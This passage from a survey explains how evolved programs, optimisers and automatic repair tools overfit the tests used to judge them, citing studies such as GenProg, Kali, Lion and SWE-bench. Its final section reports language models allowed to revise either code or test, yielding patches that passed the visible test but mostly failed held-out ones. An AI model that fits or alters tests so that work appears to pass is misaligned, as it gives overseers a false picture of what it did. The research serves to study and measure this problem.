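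Cartlidge and Bullock show this with a deliberately simple game in *Learning lessons from the common cold*. A candidate is a string of 100 binary digits, and its strength is the number of 1s. A test consists of two such strings, and its strength is the number of positions where at least one of them has a 1. The stronger side wins. With random digits, a candidate has a strength of about 50 and a test about 75, so the tests have a built-in advantage.

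In a typical run, both sides improved quickly at first. From about generation 75 to 450, the tests won every game, and mutation moved the candidates back towards 50. When Cartlidge and Bullock gave each test three strings, the tests took the lead immediately and kept it. Cartlidge and Bullock expect a similar imbalance with sorting networks, because at the start of a run it is much easier to produce a list that defeats a network than a network that sorts lists.

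Another kind of failure is cycling, which Pagie and Mitchell say was common in earlier experiments on the majority task. The test rows came to contain mostly 0s, so rules that always answered 0 took over. The tests then shifted to rows of mostly 1s, which those rules got wrong, so rules that always answered 1 replaced them, and the cycle repeated. A rule that always answers 0 can score 100% on the current tests but only 50% on new rows.

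Cycling depends on candidates losing the ability to pass earlier types of test, and nothing prevents this once those tests disappear from the population. One remedy is to keep strong opponents from earlier generations in an archive, sometimes called a hall of fame, and use them alongside the current ones. The drawback is that every candidate then has to face more tests.

Spreading the populations over a grid may also help, because different types can survive in different places. Pagie and Mitchell used a grid, and in one run they tried five of the final rules on test rows from earlier generations. The rules did better on the old deceptive rows than on random rows with the same proportion of 1s, so they had kept the ability to handle them. But in his sorting experiments, Cartlidge found that the same families of networks and tests meet repeatedly on a grid, which lets the tests specialise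 in their neighbours' weaknesses and makes disengagement more likely.

### Rewarding moderately hard tests

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy for disengagement is to stop giving the highest reward to the hardest tests. Cartlidge's thesis gives the formula

reward = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where x is a test set's score divided by the best score of any test set in the population, and λ sets the value of x that earns the most. With λ = 1, the hardest set gets the highest reward, as in Hillis's experiment. With λ = 0.5, a set that does half as well as the hardest gets a reward of 1, and the hardest gets 0. If the hardest set of 40 lists defeats a network on all 40, the ideal set is one that defeats it on 20. If every test set defeats every network completely, they all get 0, and the first mutant set with a list that some network can sort has an immediate advantage.

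In the digit-counting game, Cartlidge and Bullock gave the highest reward to tests that let candidates win about a quarter of the time. Three-string tests had gained a permanent lead under the old reward, but after this change every run with them stayed competitive.

They then tried this reward on 13-input sorting networks, again with 30 runs per condition. It clearly improved the networks when each population had only 25 members, but the advantage shrank at 50 and again at 100. This fits their explanation, since a small population is more likely to lose every game at once. However, they call the sorting results only suggestive. In Cartlidge's later experiments on a grid, moderate rewards significantly beat both random tests and the hardest tests at every population size from 25 to 225.

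Moderate rewards can also reduce cycling. Cartlidge designed a game in which each test randomly requires one of two skills, and a candidate that perfects one tends to lose the other. When the hardest tests earned the most, the candidates kept switching between the two skills. He then made candidates share the credit for beating the same test, a common way to preserve variety. The population split into two lasting groups of specialists, each lacking one of the skills. With λ = 0.5 and no sharing, the candidates became generalists that could sometimes pass either kind of test.

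Easier tests also put less pressure on good candidates. Cartlidge measured this in a version of the digit-counting game in which he copied the tests into the candidate population every generation, so that neither side could get ahead of the other. Rewarding the hardest tests brought the populations to 99.1% of the maximum. A moderate reward brought them to 94.8%, and λ = 0.5 brought them to only 75.1%.

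The best setting therefore depends on how close the contest is, which changes during a run. Cartlidge tried adjusting λ automatically, raising it when a population's scores were well spread and lowering it when they bunched together. This reached 99.2% in the balanced game, but on sorting networks it did no better than a fixed moderate reward. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) replaced his hand-written rule with one that learns how to adjust the setting. The paper reports that, on sorting networks and maze navigation, the learned rule was more efficient than both a fixed moderate reward and a layered archive of earlier candidates and tests.

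## Evolved programs shortened after they pass their tests

Instead of evolving the tests, researchers can shorten the winning program afterwards while keeping its results on the tests the same. Researchers in genetic programming, which applies evolutionary search to computer programs, discovered the benefit by accident. They were shortening evolved programs to make them readable, and noticed that some programs that had failed on new inputs now passed. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) tested the effect on about 900 programs in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*.

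### Deletion by trial and error

The programs were in Push, a language designed for evolution. Push accepts instructions in any order, and an instruction that lacks the data it needs simply does nothing. A Push program therefore still runs after losing random pieces, which makes simplification easy:

1. Run the program on every visible test and record its error on each.
2. Delete one or a few random pieces.
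3. Run the shorter program on the same tests. If every error is unchanged, keep the shorter version. Otherwise restore the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of steps.

Helmuth and colleagues used 10,000 simplification steps, which take as many program evaluations as ten generations of evolution with 1,000 programs. Evolution often runs for hundreds of generations, so simplification adds little computation.

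As an invented example, suppose evolution has produced this program for finding the largest of three numbers:

1. If the first number is above 90, return 97 and stop.
2. Set m to the first number.
3. If the second number is larger than m, set m to the second number.
4. Add 5 to m.
5. Subtract 5 from m.
6. If the third number is larger than m, set m to the third number.
7. Return m.

The program passes all three visible tests, which are (3, 8, 5), (97, 12, 40) and (6, 2, 9). Line 1 is a special case that gives the right answer on the test starting with 97, but it also returns 97 for the new input (95, 99, 3), where the answer should be 99. Simplification might go like this.

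| Deletion tried | Effect on the tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Line 3 | 3, 8, 5 now gives 5 | Restored |
| Line 4 | 3, 8, 5 now gives 5 | Restored |
| Lines 4 and 5 together | None | Deleted |
| Line 1 | None | Deleted |
| Line 6 | 6, 2, 9 now gives 6 | Restored |

The remaining four lines find the largest of any three numbers. Lines 4 and 5 can only be deleted together, which shows why it helps to delete more than one piece at a time.

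Deleting lines 4 and 5 doesn't change the answer to any input, so it can't improve the program's real performance. Most earlier simplification methods in genetic programming used algebra and made only this kind of change. The improvement comes from deleting line 1, which affected the program's answers to new inputs but wasn't needed to pass the tests. Both deletions lower the Occam bound because a shorter program passes the same tests, but only deleting line 1 lowers the actual error rate.

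The procedure could delete line 1, the special case for 97, 12, 40, only because the rest of the program already handled that test correctly. Otherwise, deleting the line would have changed the error, and the procedure would have put the line back. Simplification therefore can't fix a program that has memorised its tests. It can also delete code the program needs, as it would have done with line 6 if the tests hadn't included 6, 2, 9.

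### Results on 24 programming exercises

Helmuth and colleagues used exercises from introductory programming courses. In earlier work, researchers had used a system called PushGP to run evolution 100 times on each exercise. For 24 exercises, the team took every program that had passed all its visible tests, between 1 and 100 programs per exercise. Because random deletions can lead to different results, they ran each of five simplification methods 100 times on each program. A program counted as generalising only if it also passed every held-out test.

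| Before simplification | Trials | Generalised afterwards | Failed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed on held-out tests | 156,404 | 53,787 (34%) | 102,617 (66%) |
| Passed held-out tests | 293,000 | 289,265 (98.7%) | 3,735 (1.3%) |

Overall, shortening raised the share of programs that generalised from 65% to 76%. It rarely damaged programs that already generalised, which matters because an engineer with a real problem doesn't know in advance whether a program generalises.

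The trial counts make the evidence look larger than it is. With 500 trials per program, the 156,404 trials in the first row come from only about 313 programs. The totals also give more weight to exercises that evolution solved often. Two exercises supplied 100 programs each, while two others supplied one each. Helmuth and colleagues therefore also ranked the methods within each exercise and averaged the ranks, so that every exercise counted equally. All five methods still did significantly better than leaving the programs alone.

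One method deletes pieces of the program directly, including unnecessary pairs of parentheses. The other four switch off instructions in the genome, a list of instructions that PushGP translates into a program. Two of these four sometimes switch an instruction back on, which may help them out of a dead end. Two can also replace an instruction with a placeholder that does nothing. This keeps the number of instructions the same, which matters because some Push programs use the number of instructions waiting to run as a constant.

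| Method | Average rank for small size | Average rank for generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Delete from the program | 1.87 | 3.67 |
| Genome, backtracking and placeholders | 2.13 | 2.73 |
| Genome, backtracking | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| Genome, placeholders | 3.60 | 3.29 |
| Genome, switching off only | 4.60 | 3.33 |
| No simplification | 6.00 | 4.96 |

Direct deletion produced the smallest programs but ranked last of the five methods for generalisation (rank 1 is best). The differences in generalisation weren't significant, so this isn't evidence that direct deletion is worse, but it does suggest that the smallest program isn't always the best. Helmuth and colleagues think direct deletion may have produced the smallest programs by removing parentheses, which count towards length but may have little to do with overfitting.

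Simplification made results worse on only one exercise, Double Letters. Evolution had found six programs for it, and five kept working after simplification. The sixth had generalised before simplification, but only 37 of 100 versions simplified by direct deletion did, and 45 of 100 simplified by the simplest genome method.

Among programs that initially failed held-out tests, those that shrank below about 25 pieces were much more likely to generalise afterwards. Helmuth and colleagues describe this as correlation, "if not causation". But the comparison pools all 24 exercises, and harder exercises may require longer programs and also make general solutions harder to find. The five exercises with the worst generalisation were among those whose programs stayed largest. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that these programs consist of many special cases for individual tests, which deletion can't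 repair.

### Penalties during the search

Evolved programs contain so much removable code partly because many forms of genetic programming suffer from bloat, meaning that programs grow without a matching gain in score. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) lists five theories of why this happens. Several involve crossover, which makes a new program by replacing a branch of one program with a branch of another. A program full of inactive code is more likely to keep its score after crossover, because the replaced branch is often inactive. Inactive branches also tend to be small, so replacing one with an average-sized branch makes the program larger. Another theory is that more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so once a search stops finding better programs, it drifts towards longer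 ones with the same score.

Helmuth and colleagues say that PushGP has no general tendency towards growth, yet most of its programs shrank to half their length or less when simplified after the search. Programs can therefore contain unnecessary code even when growth is prevented during the search.

The usual simplicity penalty subtracts a cost for size:

selection score = test score − c × size

Suppose a program's score is the number of tests it passes minus c times its number of instructions. Program A passes 95 of 100 tests with 40 instructions, and program B passes 90 with 10. With c = 0.1, A scores 91 and B scores 89, so A ranks higher. With c = 0.2, A scores 87 and B scores 88, so B ranks higher. A very small c has little effect, while a large one fills the population with tiny, inaccurate programs. Dabhi and Chaudhary note that the right value depends on the problem and is hard to choose.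 Some later methods adjust c during the run.

In *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues write that several papers, including Zhang and Mühlenbein's 1995 work on balancing accuracy and parsimony, had interesting results using size pressure to improve generalisation. They also cite a 1999 study by Cavaretta and Chellapilla in which a bias towards simple solutions sometimes increased the error on new data.

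In their own experiments, Gagné and colleagues used program size only to break ties, so they didn't have to choose c. The search selected the program with the lower error, or the smaller program if the errors were equal. They evolved classifiers for six real data sets, including medical records, credit applications and junk mail, with 100 runs for each version of the method.

They also tried setting aside a third of the training data as a validation set. In each generation, they validated only the classifiers that no other classifier beat on both size and error. At the end, they chose the classifier with the lowest validation error over the whole run. These were the average results for predicting the approval of credit applications in Germany.

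| Method | Error on training data | Error on new data | Program size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22.7% | 29.3% | 175 |
| Size as tie-breaker | 22.6% | 29.1% | 142 |
| Validation set | 25.3% | 29.5% | 78 |
| Both | 25.7% | 29.6% | 55 |

Using both methods cut the average size by more than two thirds, but the error on new data barely changed. The gap fell from 6.6 to 3.9 points only because the chosen classifiers did worse on the training data. On breast cancer records, the average size fell from 83 to 6.5, while the error on new data went from 3.4% to 3.3%. Across the six data sets, no version was clearly more accurate than the others.

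Smaller classifiers are easier to understand, and the combined method used 45% to 85% less computation than the baseline. On four of the six data sets, its error on new data also varied less from run to run. But these results don't support the idea that a simplicity penalty improves real performance.

The validation set didn't give a reliable estimate of error either. Gagné and colleagues were surprised by how much validation errors differed from errors on new data. They suggest they were still testing too many classifiers on the validation set in each generation, so some did well on it by luck.

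### Why the results differ

Programming exercises have exact answers, and a short correct program often exists. Credit records don't determine exactly who will get a loan, so a classifier can lower its training error by fitting chance patterns in the data. Simplification that keeps the training error constant would preserve that fit, because deleting the code responsible would raise the error. Helmuth and colleagues suggest that the strong correlation they found between size and generalisation may depend on the type of problem, and they recommend repeating the experiment on classification and on symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits numerical data.

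The timing of simplification may also matter, because code that does nothing in one program can become useful in a descendant when a change elsewhere supplies the data it needs. A search that removes such code early loses possible routes to better programs. Dabhi and Chaudhary report that simplifying programs during evolution can make a population settle too soon on similar solutions, and earlier attempts to do this in Push had mixed success. Helmuth and colleagues avoided this problem by simplifying programs only after the search was over.

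Newer methods try to simplify during the search without losing accuracy. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, describes one that groups expressions with nearly the same predictions, so the search can replace a long expression with a shorter one. The thesis's English abstract says the resulting models are simpler and more accurate, but its Portuguese abstract says only that they are simpler and equally accurate.

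Size is also a poor measure of complexity in symbolic regression. *Evolving Simple and Accurate Symbolic Regression Models via Asynchronous Parallel Computing* (Sambo, Azad and colleagues, 2021) compares 9x + 6x + 3x + 2x + x with sin(x). The first is much longer but simplifies to 21x, a straight line. Length also fails to separate sin(2x) from sin(9x), which fluctuates far more. A penalty on length would favour sin(9x) over the unsimplified straight line.

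Sambo and colleagues instead measure complexity by how long a formula takes to compute. Their method evaluates many formulas at once and adds each to the breeding population as soon as it finishes, so quick formulas can start breeding sooner. On six regression problems, this method produced more accurate formulas than ordinary genetic programming or a version that limited size. The size-limited version produced the simplest formulas, but they were less accurate on new data.

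Helmuth and colleagues acknowledge contrary results, citing studies, including a 2010 paper by Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva, in which program size and generalisation weren't always correlated. Vanneschi and colleagues also tried measuring complexity by how sharply a formula's slope changes, but according to Sambo and colleagues, reducing this measure didn't necessarily reduce overfitting either. Dabhi and Chaudhary go further, calling bloat and overfitting independent phenomena, so that removing one need not remove the other. That seems too strong as a general claim, given how often simplified Push programs started to generalise. But it is a reasonable warning that a long program may be harmless and a short one may still overfit.

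### Rewarding simplicity only after success

A search can start rewarding simplicity partway through. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (Rosin, 2019) does this with MAKESPEARE, a system that writes programs in a language close to a processor's own instructions. Each program has a fixed number of slots and earns points for correct outputs. It earns an extra point for each slot holding an instruction that does nothing, but only if it passes every visible test, so it can't gain this bonus by giving up a test.

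Rosin compared programs for 18 problems that the system had solved. Most of these problems had held-out tests far larger than the visible ones. In many array problems, for example, the visible tests had up to 21 numbers and the held-out tests had up to 2,001.

| Programs that passed all visible tests | Share that passed all held-out tests |
|---|---|
| All those accepted during the runs | 79.9% |
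| Final simplified program from each run | 84.3% |
| Final programs from runs that reached the smallest size found | 100% |

These are averages over the 18 problems, so a few easy problems don't dominate them. Simplification helped less than it did in Push, and the trend reversed on one problem.

The 100% figure suggests that it is useful to run the search many times and keep the shortest program, but for some problems the figure is based on very few programs. For three problems, only one run produced a program that passed all the held-out tests, so the smallest-size group can contain only that program. One of these was a fast sorting program. At the original time limit, none of the sorting programs that had passed the visible tests could handle held-out lists of up to 100,001 numbers. The shortest one passed after Rosin relaxed the limit.

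A bonus for shortness that starts only after a program passes its tests can't stop the search from collecting special cases before then. Rosin found that special cases built up under ordinary hill climbing, which accepts any change that does at least as well. In one task, the program had to count the steps in the Collatz sequence, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number x with 3x + 1 until it reaches 1. The search added small pieces of code that each fixed a few visible tests, which produced a complicated program whose score on held-out tests stopped improving.

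MAKESPEARE avoids many of these special cases by waiting before it accepts an improvement. It explores for a long period, accepts the best program it has found, and then explores again among programs that score at least as well. Small gains from special cases tend to lose to larger gains from more general code. On the Collatz task, a typical successful run first found a loop that multiplied by 3 and divided by 4 while counting steps. The loop gave many wrong answers, but its parts were useful in building the correct program. Of 30 runs with delayed acceptance, 60% solved the task completely, while none of the runs with ordinary hill climbing did. Both methods used the same simplicity bonus and maximum number of candidates, so the difference came from how the search accepted changes.

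### Lion and progressively larger tasks

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe a much larger search at Google, which ended with a simplification stage. They searched for an optimiser, the rule that sets how much to change each weight in a neural network during training. They started with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, and evolved it by adding, deleting and altering lines of code.

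The search scores a candidate optimiser by training a network with it. Chen and colleagues used small networks that trained in 20 minutes or less on one chip, but the training jobs they cared about could be over 10,000 times larger. An optimiser that worked well on small networks might therefore not work well on large ones.

The researchers saw this problem when they tested candidates on a task about 500 times larger than the one used in the search. At some point, scores on the small task kept rising while scores on the larger one began to fall, which they called meta-overfitting. It began about 15% of the way through the search in one run and about 90% in another. Across 50 runs, those that started to overfit later tended to produce optimisers that worked better on larger tasks.

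Testing every candidate at full size would have taken too much compute, so Chen and colleagues used a method they call funnel selection. They tested promising candidates from the small task on one ten times larger. Only those that beat the existing optimiser moved on to a task 100 times larger than the original.

They then simplified the programs that survived. By the end of a typical search, about 70% of a program's statements had no effect on its output. Removing these cut the programs to about a third of their original length. Evolution had needed some of this redundant code because each mutation could affect only one statement, so larger changes had to build up over several steps.

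The next deletions did change behaviour slightly. Chen and colleagues removed two functions, a limit on the gradient and an arcsine, after finding no loss of quality without them. They also noticed that three lines of code together divided a number by its own absolute value, which leaves only its sign. After further rewriting by hand, they had a short optimiser called Lion. Its core is

update = sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g)

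new m = 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g

where g is the current gradient for a weight and m is a running average of past gradients. The sign is +1 or −1, so an average gradient of 0.003 produces the same size of step as one of 2. A separate term shrinks every weight slightly. Lion stores only one running average for each weight, while AdamW stores two, so it uses less memory.

The constant 0.99 also came from an approximation. The discovered program updated its average in two stages, with constants of 0.899 and 1.109. Chen and colleagues rounded these to 0.9 and 1.1, whose product is 0.99. The product of the original constants is about 0.997, so past gradients affected the average for roughly three times as long in the discovered program as in the simplified one.

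They simplified partly on the intuition that simpler programs are more likely to generalise. They reported no loss in quality, which is weaker evidence than the increase Helmuth and colleagues measured. The result supports simplification as a way to get an optimiser that needs less computation and is easier to read, but it doesn't separate any effect on the gap between test scores and real performance from the effect of funnel selection.

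Simplifying the formula further did reduce accuracy. When Chen and colleagues used a single averaging constant for both lines, a small image network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.5% to 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.9%. Two earlier optimisers discovered by automated search reached 77.4%.

Lion worked well on several tasks far larger than those used in the search. A larger image network trained with Lion, without strong alteration of the training images, reached 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for AdamW. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set from Recht and colleagues, Lion scored 64.8% and AdamW 61.9%. In one image-generation task, Lion matched AdamW's final result with 2.3 times fewer training steps.

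Lion's advantage was smaller or absent elsewhere. It did little better on an older type of image network, and it probably has no advantage when each training step uses fewer than 64 examples. Language models with up to 7.5 billion parameters, trained with Lion on a very large collection of text, predicted the next token no better than those trained with the existing optimiser. They did slightly better on average on a set of language tasks, but Chen and colleagues consider next-token prediction arguably the more reliable measure. The researchers suggest that large, high-quality data sets reduce the differences between optimisers. The team that discovered Lion ran all these comparisons, chose the tasks and tuned the competing optimisers.

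## Program repair tools that fit the test suite

Automatic repair tools change a faulty program until its tests pass, and they often do so by deleting code the program needs. Much of the code in an evolved program does nothing useful and can usually be deleted safely, but most of the code in a hand-written program is there for a reason, even if no test exercises it.

### Repair by trial and error

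Researchers call the most common approach generate-and-validate repair. The tool starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. The failing tests show what to repair and the passing tests show what to preserve. GenProg, an influential early tool for programs in the language C, uses genetic programming:

1. Run the tests and record which parts of the program run during the failing ones. These parts are the suspects.
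2. Create a population of random patches. Each patch deletes suspect code or inserts code copied from elsewhere in the same program.
3. Apply each patch and score it by a weighted count of the tests that the program now passes.
4. Recombine and mutate the better patches, and repeat until one passes every test or time runs out.

GenProg copies code from the same program because a programmer who made a mistake in one place has often written the correct code in another. A simpler tool, TrpAutoRepair (also published as RSRepair), tries one random edit at a time and abandons a patch at its first failed test.

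As an invented example, suppose a bank uses this function for cash withdrawals:

1. If the amount is greater than or equal to the balance, refuse and stop.
2. Subtract the amount from the balance.
3. Return the new balance.

Line 1 should say "greater than", because customers are allowed to empty their accounts. The first two rows below are the visible tests.

| Withdrawal | Right answer | Faulty program | Line 1 deleted |
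|---|---|---|---|
| 30 from 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 from 100 | 0 | Refused | 0 |
| 150 from 100 (new input) | Refused | Refused | −50 |

Deleting line 1 makes both visible tests pass but lets customers withdraw money they don't have. The right repair changes a single comparison. GenProg can't make that change unless the correct comparison already appears elsewhere in the program. Adding the third row to the visible tests would rule out the deletion, but it might leave GenProg without a patch.

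### Patches judged by independent tests

Most early evaluations judged patches by the same tests that the tools had used to find them. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used separate tests for finding and judging patches. It collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six small assignments in a beginners' course. Each assignment had two independent suites of 6 to 10 tests. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements. A tool called KLEE generated most of the other by analysing a correct solution, so that the tests covered every branch of it.

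The main experiment gave the repair tools the instructor's tests and held out the KLEE tests. GenProg found at least one patch for 60% of the 778 programs that failed some of the instructor's tests, and TrpAutoRepair found one for 57%. Every accepted patch passed all the instructor's tests, but the median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the held-out tests. The averages were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

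Smith and colleagues also gave the tools random portions of the visible suite, from a quarter of the tests to all of them. When the tools had more visible tests, their patches passed more of the held-out tests. The trend was statistically clear, though the number of visible tests explained only a small part of the variation between patches.

The origin of the tests made a larger difference. When the researchers swapped the two suites, patches that passed all the KLEE tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches that passed all the instructor's tests had done on the KLEE tests. One student's program for finding the median of three numbers shows why. It failed one KLEE test, the list 2, 0, 1, and GenProg's patch in effect added a rule that returns the third number if the second is smaller than the first and no earlier rule applies. That gives the right answer for 2, 0, 1, which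 was the only KLEE test whose second number was smaller than its first. For 6, 2, 8, the patched program returns 8 instead of 6. The program passed six of the instructor's seven tests before the patch and five after it.

The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves, and their corrections often failed held-out tests. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' patches and the tools' patches, although the students' patches varied more in quality. The students were beginners, so matching them is a low standard for the tools.

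GenProg simplifies each patch it finds by removing edits that aren't needed to pass the visible tests. Smith and colleagues compared patches before and after this step and found no significant difference in the share of held-out tests passed. The evolved Push programs, by contrast, often began to generalise after simplification. One likely reason is that GenProg shortens the list of edits, not the program. The patch for the withdrawal function is a single deletion, so this step can't shorten it.

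They also tried voting. They ran each tool 20 times on the same program and, if at least three runs produced a patch, combined the patched versions into one program that returned the most common answer. This did not significantly improve GenProg's results. It helped TrpAutoRepair negligibly, and only when the KLEE tests were the visible ones. Voting can correct errors only if the patches have different errors, and these patches were too similar.

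### Patches that only delete

The instructor's versions of the programs in this experiment had at most 24 lines, so the results may not apply to large software. But *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found worse problems in real programs. It re-examined the published patches from GenProg, RSRepair and AE, a related tool that searches in a fixed order. The main benchmark had 105 bugs in large C programs, and GenProg's developers had reported repairing 55 of them.

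For 37 of those 55 bugs, none of the patches gave correct output even on the visible tests. Some test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, and ignored its output. Once Qi and colleagues checked the output, GenProg had patches that passed every test for 18 bugs, but correct patches for only 2.

Nearly all the patches that passed were equivalent to removing one piece of functionality, for example by deleting a block of code or making a function return early. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes a line or block, forces a condition to always be true or false, or inserts an early return.

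| Tool | Bugs with a patch that passed every test | Bugs with a correct patch | Passing patches equivalent to one removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

A tool that could only delete code did at least as well as three more elaborate ones, although the published evaluation of one of the three, RSRepair, covered only 24 of the bugs. Some of the three tools' passing patches removed useful features, and others created security holes by letting data overflow the memory set aside for it.

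Removing code is sometimes the right repair. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that every correct patch from GenProg, RSRepair and AE was equivalent to a single removal. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) gives an example from the PHP language, where Kali disabled a faulty check in a function that compares pieces of text. PHP's developers fixed the bug by deleting the check.

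Qi and colleagues reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, with tests that exposed each wrong patch, and it produced no patches. One explanation is that its edits could rarely express the right repair. A later tool, SPR, can make a wider range of changes, and its possible patches include correct ones for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have produced only 3 of those. Another explanation is that the test scores did little to guide the search. Most of the bugs caused only one test to fail, so a nearly correct patch scored no higher than the unpatched program.

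Deletion has an advantage in searches like GenProg's, even though GenProg doesn't reward short programs, because the search only has to find the right place to delete and doesn't need to find correct new code. Deleting code that the visible tests barely use also rarely causes one of them to fail.

Rewarding shorter code would make this worse. Suppose the bank corrects line 1 of its withdrawal function and then runs the simplification procedure from the previous section, using the same two visible tests. Both tests pass without line 1, so the procedure deletes the corrected check. Pressure towards less code removes whatever the tests don't exercise, whether or not anyone needs it. In a hand-written program, the untested code often handles rare inputs, errors and attacks, which tests tend to miss.

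### Extra tests that look for crashes

If wrong patches get through because the tests are weak, an obvious remedy is to generate more tests. Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017), in *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, did this with a system called Opad. It uses fuzz testing, which randomly changes existing inputs and keeps changing the ones that reach new parts of the program. This produced between 452 and 31,904 new tests for each bug.

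Opad has no correct outputs to compare against for these inputs, so it uses two rules that apply to almost any program. The program shouldn't crash, and it shouldn't misuse memory, for instance by reading values that were never set. A large program may break these rules for reasons unrelated to the bug under repair, so Opad compares the patched program with the unpatched one. It rejects a patch if any test reveals a crash or memory error that the unpatched program doesn't have.

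Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches (75.2%), but 248 of the 321 were for a single bug in libtiff, a library for reading and writing images. On the other bugs it rejected 73 of 179 (41%). For the libtiff bug, it rejected every overfitted patch but also the correct one. The unpatched program had always stopped before reaching an outdated check, and the correct patch let it continue to that check, which made it crash. Opad also rejected correct patches for two other bugs.

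Opad worked better on another libtiff bug, where a condition compared a number with 1 instead of 2, so the program sometimes applied a correction for malformed images to images that were fine. One wrong patch made the condition always false, so the program never applied the correction. Fuzz testing produced malformed images that exposed the mistake. After Opad rejected 13 wrong patches for this bug, SPR reached the correct one, which raised its total of correctly repaired bugs from 11 to 12.

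Filtering out wrong patches helps a repair tool only if its search includes a correct one. Yang and colleagues point out that GenProg, AE and Kali had no more correct patches to find for these bugs, so Opad could not help them find more by rejecting wrong ones.

### The oracle problem

Opad would accept the patch that deletes the check from the withdrawal function, because a balance of −50 is neither a crash nor a memory error. A test can reject the patch only if it includes the correct output as well as the input. Computers can easily generate inputs, but finding a source of correct outputs, called an oracle, is much harder. This is known as the oracle problem.

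Many test generators get their expected outputs by running the current program and recording what it returns. For a withdrawal of 150 from 100, the faulty function correctly returns "refused", so the new test would catch the patch that deletes the check. But the function also returns "refused" for a withdrawal of 80 from 80, which is wrong. A test based on that output would fail a correct patch and pass one that kept the bug.

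Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, use this difference to separate two kinds of overfitting. A patch introduces a regression if it breaks inputs that used to work, and it is an incomplete fix if it leaves some faulty inputs unfixed. Recorded answers can expose regressions because they are right for inputs that already work, but they are wrong for faulty inputs, the only ones that can expose an incomplete fix.

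Yu and colleagues' method, UnsatGuided, is meant to discard generated tests with wrong expected answers. It works with repair tools that treat the tests as constraints and use a solver to find code that satisfies them all. UnsatGuided adds the generated tests one at a time and keeps each one if the solver can still find a patch. Otherwise, the new test probably contradicts the tests that people wrote, so UnsatGuided discards it.

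Their example is a function that should add 1 to whole numbers from 1 to 7 and subtract 1 from all others. Because of a mistake in its condition, it adds 1 only to numbers from 1 to 4. The solver may use only conditions that pick out a single range of numbers. The first two rows below use the same human-written tests, and the last row uses different ones. The starting patch in each row passes that row's tests.

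| Starting patch | Generated test | Recorded answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to 1–9, which breaks 8 and 9 | 8 gives 7 | Right | Test kept, patch becomes correct |
| Adds 1 to 1–9, which breaks 8 and 9 | 5 gives 4 | Wrong | Test discarded |
| Adds 1 to 1–6, which leaves 7 faulty | 7 gives 6 | Wrong | Test kept, 7 stays faulty |

In the second row, the human-written tests require the function to add 1 to both 1 and 7. Any range that includes 1 and 7 also includes 5, so the wrong answer for 5 causes a contradiction. In the last row, no human-written test covers 7, so nothing contradicts the wrong answer. UnsatGuided can therefore detect a wrong answer only when the human-written tests imply the right one.

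Yu and colleagues tested the method on 224 bugs in Java programs, using the repair tool Nopol. The method reduced regressions for 16 of 19 bugs and didn't break any patch that was already correct, but it did little for incomplete fixes. They argue that this limit applies to any such method that uses generated tests. A useful test for an incomplete fix must contain an expected output that the faulty program doesn't produce, so that output has to come from another source.

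A correct version of the program would give the right output for every test input, and researchers use one to evaluate patches, but an engineer who had one wouldn't need the repair. People who know what the program should do can also supply the right outputs. Yu and colleagues describe a method by Xin and Reiss that reduces the work this takes by generating only inputs that focus on the differences between the patched and unpatched programs.

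### Language models on real repositories

A language model can take its answers from a written description of the bug. Ahmed and Shinnar (2025), researchers at IBM, tested how well this works in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, using 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported by users of Python software. One system, Agentless, wrote a patch for each problem. Another, e-Otter++, read the problem report and wrote a test that was meant to fail on the old code and pass once the problem was solved. This was the visible test, and the benchmark's own tests were held out.

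The researchers ran the experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both much weaker than current models. They defined the overfitting rate as the share of patches that failed the held-out tests, among those that passed the visible test. The rate was 21.8% for Claude (50 of 229 patches) and 33.0% for GPT-4o (58 of 176).

They then tried to improve the other patches. The model saw the code, the visible test and a record of the test run, and could revise either the code or the test for up to 15 rounds. With Claude, this produced 22 more patches that passed the visible test, but about two-thirds of them failed the held-out tests. Claude's overall overfitting rate rose to 25.5%, and GPT-4o's rose to 35.9%. These cases were harder, since the first attempt had already failed, so revision may not explain the whole increase. Claude solved a net of only four more tasks, partly because revision broke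 two patches that had been correct.

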